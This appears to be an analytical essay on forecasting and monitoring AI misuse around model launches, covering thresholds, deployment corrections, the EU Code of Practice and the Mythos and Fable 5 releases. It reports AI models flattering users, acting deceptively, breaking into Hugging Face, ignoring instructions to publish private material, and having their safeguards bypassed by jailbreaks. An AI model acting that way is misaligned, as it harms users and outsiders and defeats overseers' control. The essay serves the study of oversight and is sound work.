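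Smaller increases are easier to detect over a longer window. If misuse rises by half, from 20 reports a week to 30, a weekly threshold of 35 has about a 20% chance of being reached in a given week. A threshold of 108 over four weeks has a similar chance of a false alarm in each period and detects the same rise 87% of the time, but only after the rise has lasted four weeks. A company can use a short window for sudden surges and a long one for slow growth. When it changes how it detects abuse, it should run the old and new systems side by side for a few weeks to keep the counts comparable.

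### Responses and what they cost

O'Brien and colleagues call their responses "deployment corrections" and divide them into restrictions on users, amount of use, features, and purposes, with shutdown as the last resort. The table compares six responses. The times are rough and assume the company has already built the necessary tools.

| Response | Time to take effect | Cost to legitimate users | After the weights are public |
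|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rate limits | Minutes | Heavy users have to wait | Lost |
| Tighter filters | Hours to days | The model refuses more harmless requests | Lost |
| Identity checks | Days to weeks | Some people leave or give up privacy | Lost |
| Access for approved users only | Hours | Everyone else loses the model | Lost |
| Withdrawal | Minutes to hours | Products built on the model may fail | Stops only the developer's own service |
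| Notice to authorities | Hours | Little or none | Still available |

The right response depends on how the harm happens. Lower rate limits hinder someone who needs a model to write thousands of fake posts but not someone who needs one dangerous answer, so a filter is more useful in the second case. A company may also need to respond in two stages, first containing the problem by closing an account or admitting only approved users, then retraining the model to remove the weakness, which takes much longer.

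Companies can limit the damage from drastic measures by preparing for them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a developer agree on fallback systems with customers such as emergency services, and keep a list of users who will retain access when others lose it. They also recommend exceptions in service contracts, because a company that has promised to keep a model running could otherwise feel pressure to restore it too soon. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses have built into their software would be much harder.

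The plan must also specify who can act when senior managers are unavailable. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a model starts giving unrelated answers in the middle of the night. When users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential customers. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the night team shuts the model down completely, as the plan allows. Automatic responses suit harms that happen faster than people can meet to discuss them. O'Brien and colleagues also propose letting people use their own judgement to respond to dangers not covered by the thresholds, and cite Toyota's practice of letting any production-line worker stop the line.

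O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models, for which developers cannot enforce most of these responses. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend assessing risks more extensively before releasing such a model, and advise developers not to publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones. If usage crosses a tripwire after publication, the developer can still warn the authorities, help defenders or postpone its next release.

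### Duties to forecast and report

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report lists safety frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These frameworks work mainly as capability tripwires, naming dangerous capabilities in advance and tying test results to decisions about development and release. Some prescribe safeguards for each capability, and others require developers to reassess the risk once safeguards are in place. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that corrections after release need their own thresholds and continuous logging and monitoring.

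The European Union has gone further in making such practices mandatory. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the Act's obligations whether or not they sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

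The Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, based at least on capability, including one that the model has not yet reached. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must include its assumptions. Signatories must also leave a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer whose forecasts have usually been too low would therefore have to act earlier.

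The duties on uptake and misuse are weaker. Before release, a company must describe how it expects people to use the model, and estimate the probability and severity of each major risk. It doesn't have to forecast the number of users, and a label such as "moderate" can be enough for a risk estimate. But it must list the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for releasing the model would no longer hold, and update its report to the EU's AI Office if one of them occurs. These conditions are signposts in the sense used by Dewar and colleagues. A company could make them precise by writing, for example, that its argument assumes fewer than 50 million users. If a risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

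The Code also has deadlines for reporting serious incidents in which a model was involved, directly or indirectly.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

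The reporting period begins when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors poorly may never have to report. An early report also doesn't guarantee that regulators hear first. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

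The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some about how companies monitor models after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Checking companies' forecasts will take expertise that the office may lack. The experts who led the drafting wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of tracking where AI was heading, in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code. They called for a dedicated foresight unit.

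### GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has had warnings before two releases and treated them very differently. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the results of its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

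The testers' impressions had no threshold that required anyone to act on them, while the favourable results were numerical. OpenAI then said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not publicly identify. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved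 in other ways and was less likely to give up on hard tasks. OpenAI did not let that improvement make up for the failures. A company that uses one average score can't separate safety failures from improvements elsewhere, so it should set a separate threshold for each serious risk.

The comparison only modestly supports formal thresholds. OpenAI has not published the standard Astra failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a number fixed in advance or a judgement made after seeing the results. The company also had other reasons for caution in 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in and another model's access to an Australian health database. The GPT-4o and Astra cases both concerned the model's behaviour rather than misuse by people, but they still show how much the timing of a check matters, because GPT-4o's flaw reached the public and Astra's did not.

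### Can thresholds be trusted?

Anyone who knows a threshold can try to stay just below it. A developer might test a model half-heartedly, or train it on material that resembles the test. Attackers can spread their requests over many accounts and weeks so that no single count looks unusual. Outside evaluators make it harder for developers to game the tests, and so does the Code's requirement that companies give the AI Office random samples of test results. To make evasion harder for attackers, a company can disclose its exact usage thresholds only to a regulator, and can count usage over both short and long periods.

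Companies can also move a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. One rationale is that a company's restraint does little good if users can get the same help elsewhere, but the clause also means the least careful developer can influence everyone's thresholds.

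Companies need room to revise their thresholds, because the first ones are partly guesses. Karnofsky notes that companies published theirs without explaining how they chose them, and he favours starting with rough versions and refining them. The Code allows companies to change their frameworks but requires them to record what they changed and why. A company could add a rule that no change applies to a model already in testing. Separating the person who checks the threshold from the people who want to launch would also help. The Code calls for an executive who supports and monitors risk management and isn't responsible for research or products.

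A harder objection to answer is that companies will watch whatever is easy to count. Abuse reports are easy to count, but they leave out victims who never learn that a model was involved. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had measured whether users liked the update but not flattery, which was the problem. More indicators help only if someone has thought of the right ones, and each adds false alarms. Schuett and colleagues recommend reporting near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, which would give companies evidence of dangers they aren't counting. The most useful safeguard is probably to give a few named people the authority to stop a launch without numerical evidence, and to require anyone who overrules them to answer in writing.

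## What can be forecast when no earlier launch is comparable?

A company with no launch history of its own can take forecasts and warning thresholds from a comparable launch. But someone has to decide which earlier launches are comparable, and when a model differs enough from its predecessors, that decision can matter more than the data.

### The reference class problem

Every launch resembles some earlier launches in some respects. If R is a set of past launches that share a feature with the new one, the starting estimate is

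**P(outcome) ≈ launches in R that had the outcome / all launches in R**

The formula doesn't determine the reference class R, and different choices give different answers. Suppose that one of the last 20 frontier launches led to a serious cyberattack within three months, and that it was also one of only four that brought a large jump in hacking ability. A forecaster would start from 5% using all 20 launches, or 25% using only those four. A narrower class contains launches more like the new one, but fewer of them, and there may be none if they must also match it in price, safeguards and users.

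This problem arose in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cybersecurity tests, and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen such tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had relied on scores from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and several of the tests were too easy to separate the two models.

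GPT-5.5 was therefore a poor comparison for writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack, but it may have been a fair one for finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations published 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the increase may have come from more searching rather than a more capable model. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

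### Four ways a comparison fails

| What is new | Method that it breaks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Replaying past conversations | People seldom asked the old model for things it couldn't do |
| Access or tools | Adoption curves from earlier launches | Price, limits and defaults change how fast people can start |
| Users | Misuse rates per user from earlier launches | The share who mean harm may differ |
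| Attackers' response to the release | Extrapolating from failures in tests | Attackers stop sending the kinds of request that the developer tested |

A new capability also makes estimates of uplift less reliable, because trials with older models don't show what people can do with the new one. But it doesn't necessarily make uptake harder to forecast. If a company swaps a stronger model into an existing app at the same price, the number of users on the first day is easy to predict, even if their requests are not. ChatGPT's launch, by contrast, gave people new access to a capability that had hardly changed.

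Attackers are the hardest to account for, because they react to the developer's own measures. In a case Anthropic uncovered in 2026, it banned the accounts of an operator who resold access to Claude, and the operator returned within days under new identities, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*. A forecaster who counted banned accounts would have counted this one business as several misusers.

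### Claude Mythos and Fable 5

Mythos involved all four kinds of novelty within three months. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The free credits described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) helped defenders start quickly but made the preview a poor guide to what customers would pay. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, for a total of about 200 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026).

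In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for general access and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had them either. A forecaster who relied on that statement would probably have expected a long wait for general release. One week later, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release and described its new safeguards as robust enough.

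Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for approved organisations. Fable differs in having classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they catch. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, so this figure is not a misuse rate. In 100 million sessions, the classifiers could affect up to 5 million, and most of those might involve programmers fixing their own code.

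On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them.

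Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If so, the bypass was real but provided almost no uplift. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test on public models.

Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and agencies but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. A new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

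Fable was unavailable to the public for more than half of its first month. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention suspended general access to a model. Forecasters could not have estimated the probability of such a suspension from any class of past launches, and an adoption curve based on any of those launches would have been wrong by the fourth day.

### The demand forecast

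At launch, Anthropic expected demand for Fable 5 to be "very high, and difficult to predict". It planned to include the model in subscriptions until 22 June and then charge for it separately until it had enough server capacity. By late August, Fable's share of American companies' spending on Anthropic's tools had levelled off at 11%, according to Ramp data reported in *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore* (Landymore, 2026). Companies were adopting it more slowly than they had adopted Anthropic's previous flagship models, and adoption had not sped up as expected after the suspension ended.

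Both descriptions of demand can be true. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion in July. If Ramp's customers are typical, Fable's 11% share of that would be about $7 billion a year. Few products earn at that rate in their first summer. But Fable did less than 11% of the work, because it cost more per token. If the other 89% of spending went to models that cost half as much per token, Fable handled about 6% of the tokens.

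Anthropic's earlier flagships were a misleading reference class because customers now had cheaper models that were good enough for most tasks. The suspension and the stricter classifiers may also have reduced Fable's uptake, and the spending data can't separate these causes. A forecast of "very high" can't be scored. A forecast that Fable would take 15% to 40% of spending on Anthropic's tools by August would have been wrong, but the company could have learned from the size of the error.

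### The misuse forecasts

Semafor reported on launch day that Anthropic expected bad actors to flock to Fable after the company's warnings about Mythos. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published three months later, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the misuse cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and in that case someone tried to copy the model's abilities.

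This is encouraging, but it doesn't refute the forecast. Fable was available for only about two months of that period, and Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather than counting all of them. When the classifiers catch a request, Opus answers it, so someone who tried to misuse Fable may appear in the data as a user of Opus. The forecast was also about how many people would attempt misuse, and a report on disrupted operations provides little information about failed attempts.

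Anthropic's second forecast was that people would find many minor jailbreaks, which the Amazon report confirmed within days, and eventually a universal one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the discovery of a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, likely. Anthropic still knew of none at the end of June, but this part of the forecast had no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong.

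The tests before launch could have supported a more precise forecast. An outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of work. If discoveries come at a constant rate, this result is compatible with up to about 3 per 1,000 hours, so attackers who put in 10,000 hours after launch could be expected to find up to about 30. The true rate may be far lower, but the bounty alone could not show that.

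### When rivals would catch up

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Counted from that date, the period began on 2 December 2026 and ends in June 2027.

OpenAI was the closest rival in the spring. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was behind Mythos Preview by about four months of progress at the old pace. Both models appeared in April, so at that pace OpenAI would have caught up around August, well before the window opened. A company exactly on the trend would have caught up around November, with a 90% interval from July 2026 to May 2027.

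Companies that publish their models' weights were further behind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were due for release at the end of July. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can develop complete exploits from a given vulnerability, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results for Kimi K3 and for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June.

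| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Exploits that gave full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Averages understate what a patient attacker could do. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't get in the way. At that rate, 20 attempts would give about an 88% chance of at least one success. (One success in ten is a shaky basis for a rate, and the simulated network had no active defenders.)

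AISI warned against using the usual lag between closed and open-weight models to predict when an open-weight equivalent of Mythos will arrive. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Adding 4 to 7 months to April gives August to November 2026. But AISI measured the lag against models released before the jump in April, and the time rivals took to match small steps doesn't show how long they will need for a large one. Kimi K3's results in July support the warning.

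In early December the 6-to-12-month forecast was still unresolved, since its window had barely begun. Anthropic didn't define "Mythos-class" or "many", so people may still disagree in June 2027 about whether it came true. A better version would have named a test, a score and a number of companies.

### Harm before release

The forecasts above begin at launch, but people and computer systems are exposed to a model earlier. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the company announced it. Employees, contractors and outside testers also use models that the public never sees, sometimes in versions without safeguards.

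In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents involving models that weren't available to the public. In one, models under test broke into Hugging Face. In the other, a model ignored instructions and published material it was supposed to keep private, and OpenAI stopped using that model internally until it had improved its safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes both. Neither was misuse in the sense used here, since no person had asked for the harm, but they show that a model can affect outsiders without having any public users.

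The basic misuse calculation therefore needs to include internal users. There are few of them, but a model without safeguards may comply every time. If 2,000 employees had access to such a model and one in 10,000 attempted misuse each year, the expected number of successes would be 0.2 a year. That is far fewer than after a public launch, but an insider, or an intruder who stole the weights, could do far more damage with a stronger, unfiltered model than most outsiders could.

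Outside forecasters have little data on the period before launch. OpenAI apparently waited at least ten weeks to disclose one of the incidents. California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, but the reports are private and the law sets no minimum standard for their contents. A forecaster who compares harm before and after a launch should not assume that there was none before it.

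### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Before training a model, developers can observe weaker ones. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether such observations can predict how a stronger model will fail. They studied fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning on data with one narrow flaw can make a model misbehave much more widely, and developers usually discover this only by testing the finished model.

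The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception or flattery. For each question, a forecaster estimates the probability that training on a given dataset will make a given model noticeably more prone to a given failure. Chen and colleagues fitted their forecasting method to results from the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets not used in the fitting.

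They first asked leading AI models to give the probability directly. Shown one case in which the failure had increased and one in which it had not, these models would have ranked the first as riskier 48% to 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Chen and colleagues then broke the question into four parts and combined them with a standard formula, logistic regression:

**P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b))**

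Here α is how often this kind of failure increased in earlier training runs, and b is how often the model already fails in this way. An AI model reads the dataset to estimate γ, how consistently the data push towards this failure, and B, the strongest push towards any failure. The weights w come from the results for the weaker models. This method ranked pairs correctly 80% of the time, mostly because of B. It was also more accurate than forecasters that were given the effects of the same data on weaker models.

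The method's probabilities were useful as well as its rankings. About 22% of the test cases were failures, so always answering 22% would give an average squared error of about 0.172 (0.22 × 0.78). The method's error was 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers without the formula, ranked the pairs almost as well, but its error was 0.206, worse than always answering 22%. A company that used an AI model's probabilities without checking them against outcomes could therefore rank risks well but misjudge how large they are.

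The study supports forecasting by parts, but only for modest jumps in capability. The five "stronger" models were all weaker than the leading models that made the forecasts, and accuracy was about the same when Chen and colleagues divided the models at random. The test included no jump like the one to Mythos. The researchers also measured failure with multiple-choice questions and trained on only 1,000 examples at a time. The method predicts how training changes a model, but misuse also depends on what people want from it.

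### Parts and upper limits

The same approach can help when a launch as a whole has no precedent, because some of its parts usually do. For Fable 5, a forecaster could have estimated the number of potential users from Anthropic's existing customers, the effect of price from earlier expensive models, and the share of blocked requests from tests of the classifiers. Most of the uncertainty would then have been about the parts that were new, chiefly how many people would attack the safeguards and how soon they would succeed.

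Forecasters can still use long records for some quantities, such as the number of software vulnerabilities published each year. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks, who expected that number to keep climbing after Fable's launch instead of jumping and then settling. It had risen from around 6,500 to over 48,000 in ten years, or by about 22% a year, which gives a reasonable starting estimate of about 59,000 for the following year. That estimate may be much too low, though, because the 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked had far exceeded their baseline by May.

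Server capacity limits the use of a hosted model, whatever the demand. If a company's servers can process 500 billion tokens a day and a typical session takes 50,000, it can serve at most 10 million sessions a day. If classifiers intervene in fewer than 5% of them, there will be fewer than 500,000 interventions a day. A company can also set a lower limit. When Fable returned in July, Anthropic at first let most subscribers use no more than half of their weekly allowance on it.

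These limits hold even when no earlier launch is comparable, but they can be very loose. A company that had prepared for Fable to fill its servers would have prepared for far more use than it got by August. Limiting the number of sessions also doesn't limit the harm, because one successful session may be enough to cause it. After an open-weight release, the number of sessions has no limit either, since anyone can add servers.

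### Staged release as a source of data

If no earlier launch is comparable, a developer can create one by releasing the model to a small group first. The case for this is strong because both stages use the same model, with identical capabilities, and the data come from real work rather than tests. The developer can also stop if something goes wrong. Each stage then becomes the reference class for the next. On this view, a developer can avoid unprecedented launches by expanding access slowly enough.

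The Mythos preview produced information that nobody could have had in advance. Partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months, and it became clear that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and repairing them. This allowed Anthropic to shift its support towards repairs before the wider release.

But the preview's early users were very different from the later ones. Anthropic had picked organisations that defend important software, and most of them presumably had no wish to attack anyone. They had free credits, so their usage revealed little about demand at full price. They were also allowed to use the abilities that Fable's classifiers block, so they had no reason to look for a way around the classifiers. The preview therefore provided almost no evidence about the two most uncertain parts of the misuse forecast. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had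 a similar weakness, because the public didn't have the largest version while the company was looking for misuse.

Even a representative group of that size would have left a lot of doubt about how many people would attempt misuse. Suppose the 200 organisations had 10,000 users between them, and none attempted misuse. If those users were a random sample of the public, the share of misusers would be below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Among 100 million users, up to about 30,000 could still attempt misuse.

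To address this, a developer could follow the vetted partners with a random sample of ordinary subscribers, at the full price and with the final safeguards. If 30 out of 100,000 attempted misuse, the estimated share would be 0.03%, with a 95% range of about 0.02% to 0.04%. The sample would also give a fair estimate of demand. It would still miss attackers who wait for the full launch or open accounts because of the publicity, so the developer should treat the misuse estimate as a minimum. This approach is suitable only when the safeguards are already strong, because the sample will include some people who mean harm.

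Access to Fable expanded from about 200 vetted organisations to everyone in a single step, and within days a bypass had set off a national dispute. Releasing it first to a sample of subscribers might have revealed the bypass with less at stake, although the government could have reacted the same way. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered security professionals three tiers of access to its strongest models, which could let it compare groups under different restrictions.

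Time limits what a staged release can achieve. If rivals can match a model within a few months, a developer that spends six months on careful stages will spend the later ones collecting data about a capability that people can already get elsewhere.

### How often to revise

New evidence should quickly change a forecast based on weak comparisons. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A fourfold increase would take 16 months at the November rate but a little over nine at the February rate. A company that planned its defences in November and did not review them until a year later would have lost most of its time to prepare.

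Revising a forecast quickly is also risky, because one surprising result may not be the start of a trend. AISI did not know whether the spring models marked a new trend or a single jump. Until that was clear, a planner could have kept a forecast for each possibility and started with the preparations needed under both.

A company should also decide which events will trigger a new forecast. For Fable, these would have included the suspension, the stricter classifier, and the arrival of the cheaper Opus 5, each of which made the previous estimate of demand obsolete. Between such events, it helps to update the forecast on a fixed schedule, such as daily in the first week and weekly for the next two months.

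Frequent revision makes it easy to look accurate, because forecasting is easier just before the outcome is known. The company should keep every version of a forecast and weight each one's score by the number of days it was current. Suppose a forecaster gives a jailbreak a 10% chance for 60 days, raises it to 90% for the last ten, and the jailbreak then happens. The final forecast has a squared error of 0.01, but the average daily squared error over the 70 days is about 0.70.
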